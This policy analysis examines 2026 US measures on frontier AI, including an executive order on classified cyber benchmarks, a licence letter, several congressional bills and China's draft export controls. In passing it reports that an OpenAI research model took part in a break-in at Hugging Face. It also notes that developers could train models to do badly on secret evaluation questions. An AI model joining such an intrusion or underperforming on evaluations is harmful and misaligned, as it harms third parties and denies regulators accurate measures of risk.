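President Trump's executive order of 2 June, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to create a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber skills and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. These arrangements apply to the whole model, although the benchmark measures only its cyber skills.

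Lutnick's letter requiring a licence contradicted the purpose of this order more than its words. The order only declines to create a new licensing power. Another section leaves the departments' existing legal powers untouched, and Lutnick claimed to be using one of those.

The order's voluntary procedure looks less voluntary in light of Kessler's testimony. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalised the practice of government approval for new models. A company that has seen a competitor's product withdrawn overnight will find it hard to refuse such a request.

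Developers also had little idea what standard they had to meet. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Five Democratic senators had complained in an August letter about opaque standards for judging a model's security risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do badly on them, but that does not justify secrecy about the procedure,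 the deadlines or the right to appeal.

The executive order also has two parts that don't restrict models. One asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The other tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution targets the attack, so it doesn't burden honest programmers, but it comes after the harm and rarely reaches foreign intelligence officers.

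*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists them alongside a Chinese draft and the measures already taken in Washington.

| Measure | What it covers | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
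|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | Two named models, for all foreign nationals | Refuse a licence for any foreign use | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Executive order of 2 June | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Test them if the developer agrees | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Require approval before each release | Proposed |
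| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models, including those used only inside the company | Set safety standards, test models itself and block them | Discussion draft |
| China's draft export controls | 23 AI technologies | Require licences for exports such as deploying restricted models abroad | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July. That version set duties by developer size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. Representative Lori Trahan now sponsors the revised bill without Obernolte's formal support. According to LawAI, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos' cyber capabilities had motivated her to support an earlier draft.

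Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a legal requirement. That would give developers a known procedure, which they lacked in June, but also make the government responsible for every release. Officials will tend to be slow, because they get the blame for a dangerous model and little credit for a useful one. Both this bill and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations.

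The SAFE AI Act goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which would cover cases like the OpenAI research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. A limit on growth would directly address the rising baseline, because it would apply to the combined effect of the ten small steps, but enforcing it would still require adequate measurements of capability. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, by which time open-weight models may well have caught up with those that prompted it.

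Developers' views matter because they will lobby over the details. Rozenshtein notes that in an essay shortly before the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are under current law. Hashim favours strict rules and was writing commentary, but a company that has lost its best products to a sudden order has an understandable interest in limiting future orders.

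As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these bills cover advanced models as a whole rather than vulnerability finding alone, and leave regulators and testers to work out which abilities make a model too dangerous. This flexibility is useful because a law listing forbidden tasks would have missed the attack on HAWK's mathematics. But a regulator with the power to block a model may use it when a narrower measure would work. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to explain why a better classifier, checks on users or a delay for certain tasks would not be enough. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement under existing law, which is for the Commerce Department to publish the technical features that concern it so that every developer knows which models need a licence.

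On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The June letter did almost the reverse, restricting foreigners' use of models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

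The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. If Beijing used the licences to hold back its strongest open-weight models, attackers would have to wait longer for them, and American restrictions would be more effective. Models that Chinese companies have already released would still be available, so any standard that compares a model with what attackers can get elsewhere will have to include them.
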